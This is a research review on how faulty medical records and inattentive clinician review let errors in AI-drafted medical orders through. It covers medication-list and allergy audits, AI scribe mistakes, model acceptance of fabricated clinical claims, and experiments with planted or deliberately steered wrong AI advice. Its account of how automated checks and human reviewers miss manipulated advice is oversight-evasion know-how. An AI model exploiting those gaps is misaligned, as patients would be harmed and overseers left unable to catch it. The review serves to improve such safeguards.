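Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients*, compared three medication lists for each of 751 people aged 60 or over in the Netherlands, most of whom took at least five prescribed drugs. Practice nurses made the first list by visiting patients at home and writing down what they reported taking. The nurses had instructions not to prompt patients or use the practice's own list. The other two lists came from the records of the general practitioner (GP) and the pharmacy. The three lists differed on at least one drug for 71.9% of patients, and on 21.8% of all drugs.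 The data date from 2010 to 2012, so today's linked record systems may have fewer discrepancies.

Some of these discrepancies would not affect a gate, since a drug missing only from the pharmacy's list also counted as a discrepancy. But in 32.4% of the discrepancies only the patient mentioned the drug, and in another 19.5% only the GP's record lacked it. Together, these figures imply that the GP's record was missing roughly one prescribed drug in nine.

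A list's reliability also depends on the kind of drug. The sources differed on 15.2% of drugs for the heart and circulation, but on 44.2% of painkillers. A list is therefore more likely to be right about the lisinopril our 74-year-old takes every morning than about a tablet she takes when her knee hurts. If that tablet is ibuprofen, it adds to the bleeding risk from warfarin. About 61% of the Dutch patients also took something bought without a prescription. Few of these purchases were dangerous, but nine patients reported an anti-inflammatory painkiller and one reported miconazole, an antifungal that strengthens warfarin's effect.

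*Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* (Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported worse results for American lists. Pharmacists interviewed 224 patients right after visits to six clinics where staff routinely reviewed the medication list. Seventeen patients (7.6%) had a list with no discrepancies. On average, each list included about 2.5 drugs that the patient no longer took, and about two in five patients took something that was not on the list. The pharmacists interviewed whoever was available and willing, and these patients took about 12 drugs each, compared with about seven among all the clinics' patients. The lists of younger and healthier patients are probably more accurate.

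An outdated entry makes a gate raise alerts about interactions with a drug the patient no longer takes, while a missing entry triggers no alert. Both problems are common elsewhere too. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, an interview study of 327 patients in 2020 and 2021, found that 32% had at least one prescription drug missing from the pharmacy's printed list. Of all the prescriptions listed, 10% were out of date and 9% were duplicates, which a duplicate-therapy check might flag unnecessarily. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* found that, in a Spanish emergency department, the electronic prescription record matched what patients took in only 35.5% of cases.

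Hospital specialists may know little about the drugs a GP has started. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* describes 64 Dutch patients under close specialist care, of whom 57.8% had a discrepancy in their hospital record. Most discrepancies were drugs the patient took but the hospital had not recorded, such as inhalers and blood-pressure tablets from the GP.

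All these studies use the patient's own account as the standard, and patients forget things. In the study by Gionfriddo and colleagues, the pharmacists said they were confident in 89% of the histories.

### Allergy lists

Penicillin allergy records are unusually easy to audit because a supervised test can often show whether the patient is allergic. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* (Porter, Roleston and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 6% and 8% of adults registered with a general practice in England have a penicillin allergy on their record. When specialists formally assess such patients, they find that about 90% are not allergic. Many of the wrong labels began when someone mistook a symptom of the infection, or an ordinary side effect, for an allergic reaction.

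The best recent evidence comes from ALABAMA, a British trial that randomly assigned patients to usual care or to an allergy assessment with a skin test, a supervised dose of penicillin or both. Pulse's *Most penicillin allergy labels in GP records ‘incorrect’, study finds* reports that 88% had the label removed and 8% tested positive, none with a serious reaction. The Microbiologist reports that none of the trial's 823 patients had a history of serious reactions to penicillin, so the 88% figure should not be applied to a patient whose record describes anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

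Figures from other studies depend heavily on the method. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, a systematic review, lists a Chinese study in which skin tests and supervised doses cleared 90% of 372 patients. An American study that removed allergy labels without testing cleared 45% of 33 patients. The other 55% were not necessarily allergic, since a patient's history often can't rule out an allergy.

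If our patient resembles the people in the British trial, her allergy label is probably false. An allergy check that blocks penicillins for her also rules out pivmecillinam, a penicillin that doctors use for bladder infections and that generally affects warfarin much less than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole does. If her label is false, the check would have steered the AI toward the more dangerous drug.

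The record often lacks detail that would help a physician judge an allergy label. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that 30–50% of allergy entries lack enough information to assess the risk, partly because most record systems make the description of the reaction optional. The missing facts may be in a free-text note or a laboratory result, which an allergy rule does not check.

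A negative penicillin allergy test doesn't always lead to a corrected record. *Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients* followed 146 inpatients, of whom 144 tested negative. Staff wrote an order to update the allergy status in 145 of the charts, but the record still listed 32 of the patients with negative tests as allergic. Sixty of the 146 later returned to hospital, 20 of them with the label still in place, and 14 of those 20 needed antibiotics. Physicians gave 12 of the 14 a drug from the penicillin family despite the label. Only one of the 20 had tested positive, so at least 11 of those 12 prescriptions went to patients who had tested negative. These prescriptions would appear in an override log as dismissed allergy warnings, and a hard stop would have blocked them.

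Penicillin allergy labels can also return after they are removed. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review, cites a 2026 study in which 15 of 88 patients wrongly regained the label within a year of losing it, although the hospitals shared an integrated record system. A physician who signs an AI draft is unlikely to correct this error. *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* reports that GPs know false labels do harm but rarely challenge them because they fear for the patient and for their own professional standing.

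That caution is understandable, because in *PEN-DEL*, a Canadian project with older inpatients, one of the 24 people who lost their allergy label developed chest tightness and then an itchy rash about a week later, and staff restored the label. Most of this research starts with people who already have a label, so it provides little evidence about allergies that are missing from the record, which are the more dangerous kind of error.

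### Laboratory values

A laboratory result is usually accurate for the day the blood was drawn. Automated checks make errors when they treat an old result as current, a missing result as normal, or a number in one unit as if it were in another.

Suppose our patient's creatinine has risen from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL in the five months since her last test. With her age and weight, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives (66 × 60) ÷ (72 × 2.0) × 0.85, or about 23 mL/min. The usual guidance is to halve the dose of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole between 15 and 30 mL/min and to avoid the drug below 15. She should therefore get at most half the dose that the gate passed. The table shows how a rule with a minimum of 30 mL/min would handle different versions of her data.

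| What the software reads | Clearance it calculates (mL/min) | Full dose |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL from five months ago | 42 | Passes |
| Today's creatinine, 2.0 mg/dL | 23 | Stopped |
| Today's creatinine, with her weight in pounds (132) entered as kilograms | 51 | Passes |
| Today's creatinine, with 2.0 read as µmol/L | About 2,070 | Passes unless the rule also has an upper limit |
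| Today's creatinine in µmol/L (177), read as mg/dL | 0.3 | Stopped |
| No creatinine | None | Passes if the rule only looks for low numbers |

The most absurd numbers are the easiest to catch. A simple limit on plausible values would reject a clearance of 2,070 mL/min, which no living patient has. The weight error is harder to catch because 51 mL/min is an ordinary result for a woman of 74. A rule would have to compare the new weight with earlier ones, which it could do only if the record held them.

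Missing results are risky because many rules alert only when a value is below a limit, and a missing value never triggers them. A blood test done at another hospital last week may be missing from the record. Even a recent result can mislead. The formula for estimating kidney function assumes that creatinine is stable, but after a sudden kidney injury the level takes days to rise, so a sample from this morning can make the kidneys look better than they are.

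### Errors that AI software adds to the record

AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the notes, now produce some of the text that later checks rely on. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, at a National Academies workshop in Washington in April 2026, the emergency physician Lee described how a scribe might leave out a symptom and a busy physician might sign the note after five seconds. The next AI summary is based on the signed note, so it repeats the error as confirmed history. Lee called this "laundered history". He also cited a comparison of six scribes from different vendors, all of which made errors.

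Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a case at the same workshop. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

If nobody corrects that line, an ordering agent that reads the note may draft a tacrolimus refill. The dose would match the old prescription and the note would support the order, so the automated checks would probably find nothing wrong. The error is easiest to catch while the sources still conflict. If the physician has taken the drug off the medication list, a check that compares the list with the note can flag the difference. Software that updates the list from the note would remove the conflict and make the mistake harder to find.

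Repetition can also make a single error look like corroboration. Suppose 2% of notes misstate whether a patient takes a certain drug. Two notes written independently would both be wrong about 0.04% of the time. If software drafted the second note from the first, both would be wrong close to 2% of the time, but a reader would see the same agreement in either case. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a similar problem in chains of agents, where each program treats the previous one's output as authoritative.

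Some scribe errors are so strange that a physician will notice them even when skimming. Another speaker at the workshop showed a note recording that a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a kayak, a yacht, a funicular and dozens of other vehicles. A mistaken "Continue tacrolimus" is harder to notice because it looks like any other line in a plan.

Scribes can also leave out the reasons for a decision. One of the notes Yazdany wrote herself explained why she wanted to reduce a patient's steroids and what to do if another drug upset the patient's stomach. A plan written by the scribe listed only drugs, doses and a referral. Without the reasons, a later reader can't tell whether a missing blood test was an oversight or a choice.

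### Whether language models notice false entries

A second model might spot false statements in the record. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used short invented cases and false health claims from Reddit, and asked each model to identify anything medically incorrect.

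Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the fabricated advice in 46.1% of the clinical notes and 8.9% of the Reddit posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports an overall rate of nearly one third across all three kinds of text. Both accounts describe 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts.

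The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma, which newer systems have replaced. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Among the models that reliably answered, GPT-4o accepted the fewest, at 10.6% across all the material. Current models would probably do better, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patient data may be using one of the weaker ones.

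Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that for these models the wording of a claim matters more than its truth. The gap between clinical notes and Reddit fits that conclusion, but it could also have other causes, such as the different false claims in each set. A model that rejects a post recommending rectal garlic may still accept a discharge note that tells a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk, because the second claim is less obviously wrong. The models also did well on the invented cases, which physicians had checked for realism, so clinical content alone does not seem to make them accept false claims. Klang's conclusion is supported more directly by the finding that models accepted more false claims when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed them. A physician's signature on a note might have the same effect.

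The study probably understates the difficulty of checking records. General medical knowledge is enough to reject the cold milk, but it would not reveal that this patient stopped tacrolimus last week. The models were also prompted to look for errors. An agent reading a discharge note to draft a prescription may be less alert to them.

### What counts as the right plan

Even with a perfect record, testers need an answer key to decide whether a plan is wrong, and many clinical decisions have several defensible answers. One way to make a key is to use a panel of experts. In the NOHARM benchmark, an error counts as severe only if three physicians agree, which excludes disputed cases but also some errors that really are severe. If each physician recognises a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three will agree on only about 51% of such errors. A unanimous panel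 can show that a gate stops plans nobody would defend, but not which of two reasonable antibiotics is better.

Clinical guidelines offer a cheaper answer key that testers can update. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers and a physician at New York University used AI to turn 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into branching treatment rules. The software then wrote patient cases to fit the branches and checked each case against its source article. The main benchmark has 3,200 scenarios. A language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, grades each plan from 1 (a major deviation) to 4 (acceptable), and only a 4 counts as following the guideline.

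The researchers also wrote 731 scenarios in which the American and international editions recommend different things, and 630 based on changes between December 2025 and September 2026. Whether a plan is correct can therefore depend on where and when it is used, so an answer key based on guidelines needs to specify a place and a date.

Nine primary care physicians followed the guidelines in 50.5% of 200 scenarios on their own and in 70.0% after seeing AI recommendations. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from a guideline, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes, or what the local hospital can provide, so the 50.5% figure does not mean the physicians were wrong half the time. Some of the improvement may reflect plans that match the answer key better without being better for the patient. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, took the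 test and graded the answers, so they may share mistakes that the researchers' checks against the source articles did not remove.

An answer key based on guidelines can show whether a plan follows current advice for the patient as described. Software wrote the description, so it is true by construction, with a current creatinine and a real allergy. Because the test includes no wrong records, an AI could score 100% on it and still give our patient twice the dose she should have.

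Hospitals could also use clinicians' past orders as the answer key. They already have millions of these orders, so this costs little, and it shows whether the AI behaves as local physicians do. But those physicians were working from the same faulty records. If a doctor avoided penicillin because of a false allergy label, penicillin would be scored as wrong, and an AI that repeated the mistake would get credit for it. The key becomes less reliable as AI drafting spreads, because the AI would be scored partly against its own drafts that physicians had signed without much thought.

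None of these keys measures what happened to the patient afterwards. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans in primary care but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

### What an imperfect record can still do

The checks are still worth running despite the errors these audits found in the record. If the medication list lacks one drug in nine, an interaction check that would catch 60% of dangerous combinations with a perfect list still catches about 53%.

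The more serious problem is that the physician usually reads the same list. For a drug missing from it, the reviewer's catch rate, *r*, may be close to zero unless the patient mentions the drug. Correcting the record therefore helps both the gate and the reviewer, especially with errors that neither would otherwise catch.

Asking patients to correct their own medication lists did not increase the share of accurate lists in the trial by Gionfriddo and colleagues. In three of the six clinics, patients could correct their list on a website before the visit or on a tablet in the waiting room. Pharmacists found no discrepancies in 7.5% of the lists from these clinics and 7.6% of those from the other three, although 85% of the patients who answered a survey thought the application had helped them create an accurate list. Staff rated the software, which loaded slowly and took extra clicks, 0.28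 out of 10 on average. The trial stopped early, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A narrower approach might be to ask only about what matters for the order at hand, such as whether a patient takes a blood thinner before she gets an antibiotic that interacts with one.

Allergy testing could become much simpler. CIDRAP's *Trial supports use of direct oral challenge for penicillin allergy* reports that giving low-risk patients a supervised dose without a skin test was no worse than doing the skin test first. Porter and colleagues want standard codes in the record for allergy assessment, testing and label removal. With those codes, a gate could impose a hard stop for a test-confirmed allergy and show a soft alert for an old, unexplained label that suggests a low risk.

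Showing dates and sources would help with the rest. An order screen could show "creatinine 1.1, five months ago" instead of "kidney function: normal", and mark which entries came from an AI scribe. When a result is missing or too old, a gate could abstain, holding the draft and proposing the blood test. For our patient, a few hours' wait would probably do little harm, or the physician could choose an antibiotic that does not depend on the result. The same hold could be dangerous for someone with a bloodstream infection, who needs a first dose within the hour, so the rule would have to let that dose through and prompt for the creatinine test before the second.

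## Randomized and controlled experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

An erroneous plan that passes the automated checks will usually take effect unless the clinician notices the error. To measure how often clinicians notice, researchers give them written cases or medical images with AI advice that is correct for some and deliberately wrong for others.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using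 the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

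These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, the physicians with planted errors named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The drop in accuracy was probably larger among those who consulted the AI, since wrong advice can hardly have misled physicians who never read it.

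### How physicians would have done without AI

The 62% is not quite a catch rate, because some of those physicians may have reached the right diagnosis without looking at the advice. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

Whether an AI tool improves decisions overall depends on three accuracies. Let *c* be physicians' accuracy with correct advice, *w* their accuracy with wrong advice and *u* their accuracy with no advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the tool helps on average when:

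**e < (c − u) ÷ (c − w)**

In the Pakistani trial, *c* was 90.5% for the first-choice diagnosis and *w* was roughly 62%. If the same physicians would have been right 80% of the time on their own, the AI would improve their accuracy on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its recommendations were wrong. If they would have been right 88% of the time, the limit would be about 9%. The trial's results are compatible with either level of unaided accuracy.

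Other studies did include an unaided comparison, and in two of them clinicians performed worse with wrong advice than they did alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

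The other study tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used a set of images with unusually many AI errors. Still, it shows that an AI can do harm by failing to flag a cancer, as Alberdi and colleagues had suggested for earlier mammography software.

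### Advice steered toward harm

The largest effect on treatment decisions comes from a 2026 medRxiv preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, which the physician Hudes describes in the opinion piece *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* The study gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves, with AI advice attached. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice toward a harmful choice, physicians made that choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% of harmful decisions when the advice was aligned. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

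Physicians avoided the harmful choice about half the time, although fewer than 1% of them recognized that the AI system was compromised. Most of those who avoided it presumably just preferred another treatment for that patient. This protected the patient but did not alert the hospital that the system could harm others. A hospital that relied on its staff to report a compromised AI system would have received two reports from 225 users.

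The 49.4% probably overstates how often physicians would follow an ordinary AI mistake in these cases. The steered advice was chosen because it led to harm, whereas an ordinary mistake may be absurd, trivial, or close enough to a good plan to do little damage. Part of the gap between 49.4% and 2.0% may also come from the benefit of good advice, as in the Pakistani trial.

### Doctors who could see that the AI was wrong

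In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who repeatedly use a faulty tool learn from the results. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform. In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

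The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and only 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but the average rating was 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients.

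The doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients and about 14 of the 30 "low" patients would recover. The difference arises only because more "high" patients received the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but on average only about three "high" patients went untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

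In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They had more evidence for judging the drug than the doctors in the first experiment. On average, a doctor left about 19 "low" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

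In the first experiment, neither doctors' general attitude toward AI nor their view of this system's reliability made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug. A hospital may therefore learn little about how far its staff will follow an AI tool by asking whether they trust it.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had good reason to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and had no warning that the system might be unreliable. The experiments also had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that the doctors deferred because the labels came from an AI. Advice may have much the same effect whoever gives it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts. Some of the advice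 was inaccurate, and some was labelled as coming from an AI. Sánchez reports that in an experiment of this type, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

Even with these limits, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that clinicians will discover a tool's errors by using it. The doctors in these experiments saw every patient's outcome within seconds, but a physician who signs the antibiotic order for our patient on warfarin may never hear that the patient bled a week later, especially if she goes to a different hospital.

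### Experience, training and the kind of task

The best-known figures on experience come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, before most hospitals had any language-model tools. Sánchez summarises it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

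| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups scored within three points of each other, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see almost no difference between a beginner and an expert. The experts did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestions were wrong, but they still answered most of those cases incorrectly.

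Other imaging studies differ on how much experience protects readers from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and some of the AI's marks were false. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. By contrast, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found no significant difference by experience. Its participants had a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

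The type of advice may explain some of this disagreement, although all the studies are small. An aneurysm mark points to one spot, where an expert can look and recognise a harmless variation in the vessel. A BI-RADS suggestion is a judgment about the whole image, so there is no single place to check. Similarly, Sánchez hypothesises that AI has helped with detection in mammography and colonoscopy, but not clearly with open-ended diagnosis, because a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. He notes that nobody has tested this directly. If he is right, physicians should be better at catching an excessive dose, which they can compare with a reference table, than an antibiotic for an infection the patient does not have.

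A doctor can diagnose a patient correctly and still order the wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave misleading AI estimates of cancer risk to residents (doctors in specialist training) who were reading breast images. Their accuracy on what to do next fell significantly, but their accuracy on the BI-RADS category did not. When residents had chosen the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An experiment that scores only the diagnosis may therefore miss much of the harm that wrong advice does to orders.

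There is less evidence on training. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more instruction in AI than most of their colleagues are likely to receive, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether their 20 hours of training helped. The same research group, in Lahore, has since run a trial of warnings with a newer model. A general warning may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

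### When physicians improved on poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong advice using an AI system's own mistakes instead of planted errors. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with fluids and drugs called vasopressors. The AI's recommendations had been better than the original clinicians' decisions in a retrospective evaluation of 6,928 patients, but the AI did worse on complex cases, so the researchers built their experiment around six of those.

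Each of 228 critical care physicians in the United States chose treatments from a grid of fluid and vasopressor options, with AI advice on all but one randomly selected case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option. A physician who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. The improvement was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that poor advice made these physicians' choices worse.

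Physicians chose the AI's exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. So some of them followed bad recommendations. Others seem to have used a bad recommendation as a starting point. When the advice was poor, the share who chose a treatment one step away from the AI's on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this change could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). In those cases, the neighbouring treatments were far more often optimal than the ones further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

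The results probably differ from those of the experiments with planted errors in large part because the kinds of error differ. A slightly wrong amount of fluid is easy to adjust, and a physician who distrusts the exact figure may still end up close to the best choice. A wrong diagnosis usually can't be fixed with a small adjustment. Draft medical orders can contain either kind of error. A physician might lower a dose that looks somewhat high and still leave in place a drug the patient should not take at all.

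The format of the advice also affected physicians' choices. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. Many said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

Experiments on wrong advice leave out the good advice that an AI with natural errors also gives. In a randomized study that accompanies the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had 101 attending physicians work through six cases each, and those with AI assistance produced less harmful plans. However, physicians with access to a model do not always end up with its better answers, for whatever reason. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In terms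 of the earlier formula, reviewers who are reluctant to follow good advice are also likely to make some sound plans worse.

### From written cases to real patients

These experiments show that wrong advice can change medical decisions, sometimes substantially. They do not directly measure how many errors a physician would catch in a clinic. Some differences between the experiments and a clinic would tend to raise that number, and others would tend to lower it.

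The experiments planted errors at very high rates, in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. By comparison, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators considered 7.8% of the responses from an AI tool used in African primary care potentially harmful. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so catch rates should be lower in practice than in the experiments. But frequent errors make people more alert only if they notice some of them, and almost nobody in the neurocritical-care study noticed the manipulation. The high error rates may therefore have raised catch rates less than one would expect.

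In the African data, clinicians appeared to have fully adopted 22% of the 115 potentially harmful responses, partly adopted 37%, and not acted on 42%. More than half of this advice therefore seems to have had some influence, even at a much lower error rate. These figures are estimates because the evaluators had to infer adoption from what the clinicians did, and some clinicians might have made the same choice without the AI.

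Some errors should be easier to catch in practice than in these experiments, where participants have only a written case. A physician can ask a patient on warfarin about any bleeding, or remember that another antibiotic worked for a patient last year. Participants also know that their mistakes will not hurt anyone, so they may check less carefully than they would with a real patient. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse may also stop an error that the physician has missed.

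But written cases also make errors much easier to find. The relevant facts are usually together on a page or two, and they are true. In a clinic, the physician may have to look for an old creatinine result among hundreds of entries, and the medication list may be wrong. The Pakistani trial allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and physicians in the sepsis experiment typically took 106 seconds, whereas someone approving a long queue of refills may spend only a few seconds on each. Participants also know that researchers will examine their answers, which probably makes them more careful. One physician in the sepsis experiment described feeling that someone was watching and judging the decision.

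How researchers choose the errors can bias the result in either direction. Clinically significant errors, like those in the Pakistani trial, may be easier to spot than the average AI mistake, while advice that someone has steered toward harm may be harder to resist. None of these experiments first ran the wrong advice through a hospital's automated checks, so the errors may include obvious ones that the checks would have caught before a physician saw them.

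ChatGPT-4o is well behind current systems, but its age matters less in the Pakistani trial because the researchers wrote the errors. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the model itself was wrong. A newer model would make fewer mistakes. Physicians might trust it more and catch a smaller share of them, but the number of bad plans that get through would probably still fall.

Catch rates for AI-drafted orders are probably lower than these experiments suggest, mainly because reading times are short, errors are rare and records are unreliable. Another reason is that all of these experiments required physicians to give an answer of their own, even if they copied it from the AI, whereas a physician who receives a finished draft can accept it with a signature. Studies of signing drafts are therefore a closer test.

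## Simulated clinical work in which clinicians review and sign AI drafts

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages. An AI system had drafted a reply to each message, and the physicians could edit the draft before "sending" it. Fourteen drafts were sound and four contained a serious error. The physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

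Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot that the patient had described. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses, so a parent who followed it might have stayed home with a child who urgently needed hospital treatment.

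Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). So 25% to 35% caught each error, close to the one third in the earlier worked example. Only five physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft edited the message but left the error in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as evidence of careful review would have counted these cases as successes.

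Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. These answers are understandable because most of the drafts were fine, and a physician who misses an error has no reason to think worse of the tool. A hospital therefore can't use staff satisfaction to find out whether review is working.

### Which of these errors an automated check might remove

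A rule-based check that compares drug names in a message with a list of real ones would probably catch the misspelling. A second AI model with current guidelines might catch the vaccine advice. The other two drafts are harder to check because their main fault is a missing warning.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI judges notice missing information in clinical notes. They made flawed copies of notes and checked whether each judge scored the flawed copy below the original, which would happen half the time by guessing. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered something, but in only 50% to 63% when they had removed a fact. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate. A model-based check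 before physician review would therefore probably remove a larger share of the false statements than of the omissions, and the physician would probably miss most of the omissions that remained.

These catch rates are rough because they come from only 20 physicians and four errors. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which is high for a test of vigilance but may be close to what some tools produce. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes contained at least one verified failure, though many such failures would be less serious than a missed ketoacidosis. Biro and colleagues suspected that the error-free drafts had made the physicians less vigilant, and this effect would probably grow if errors were rarer.

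### Physicians who edited a complete draft plan

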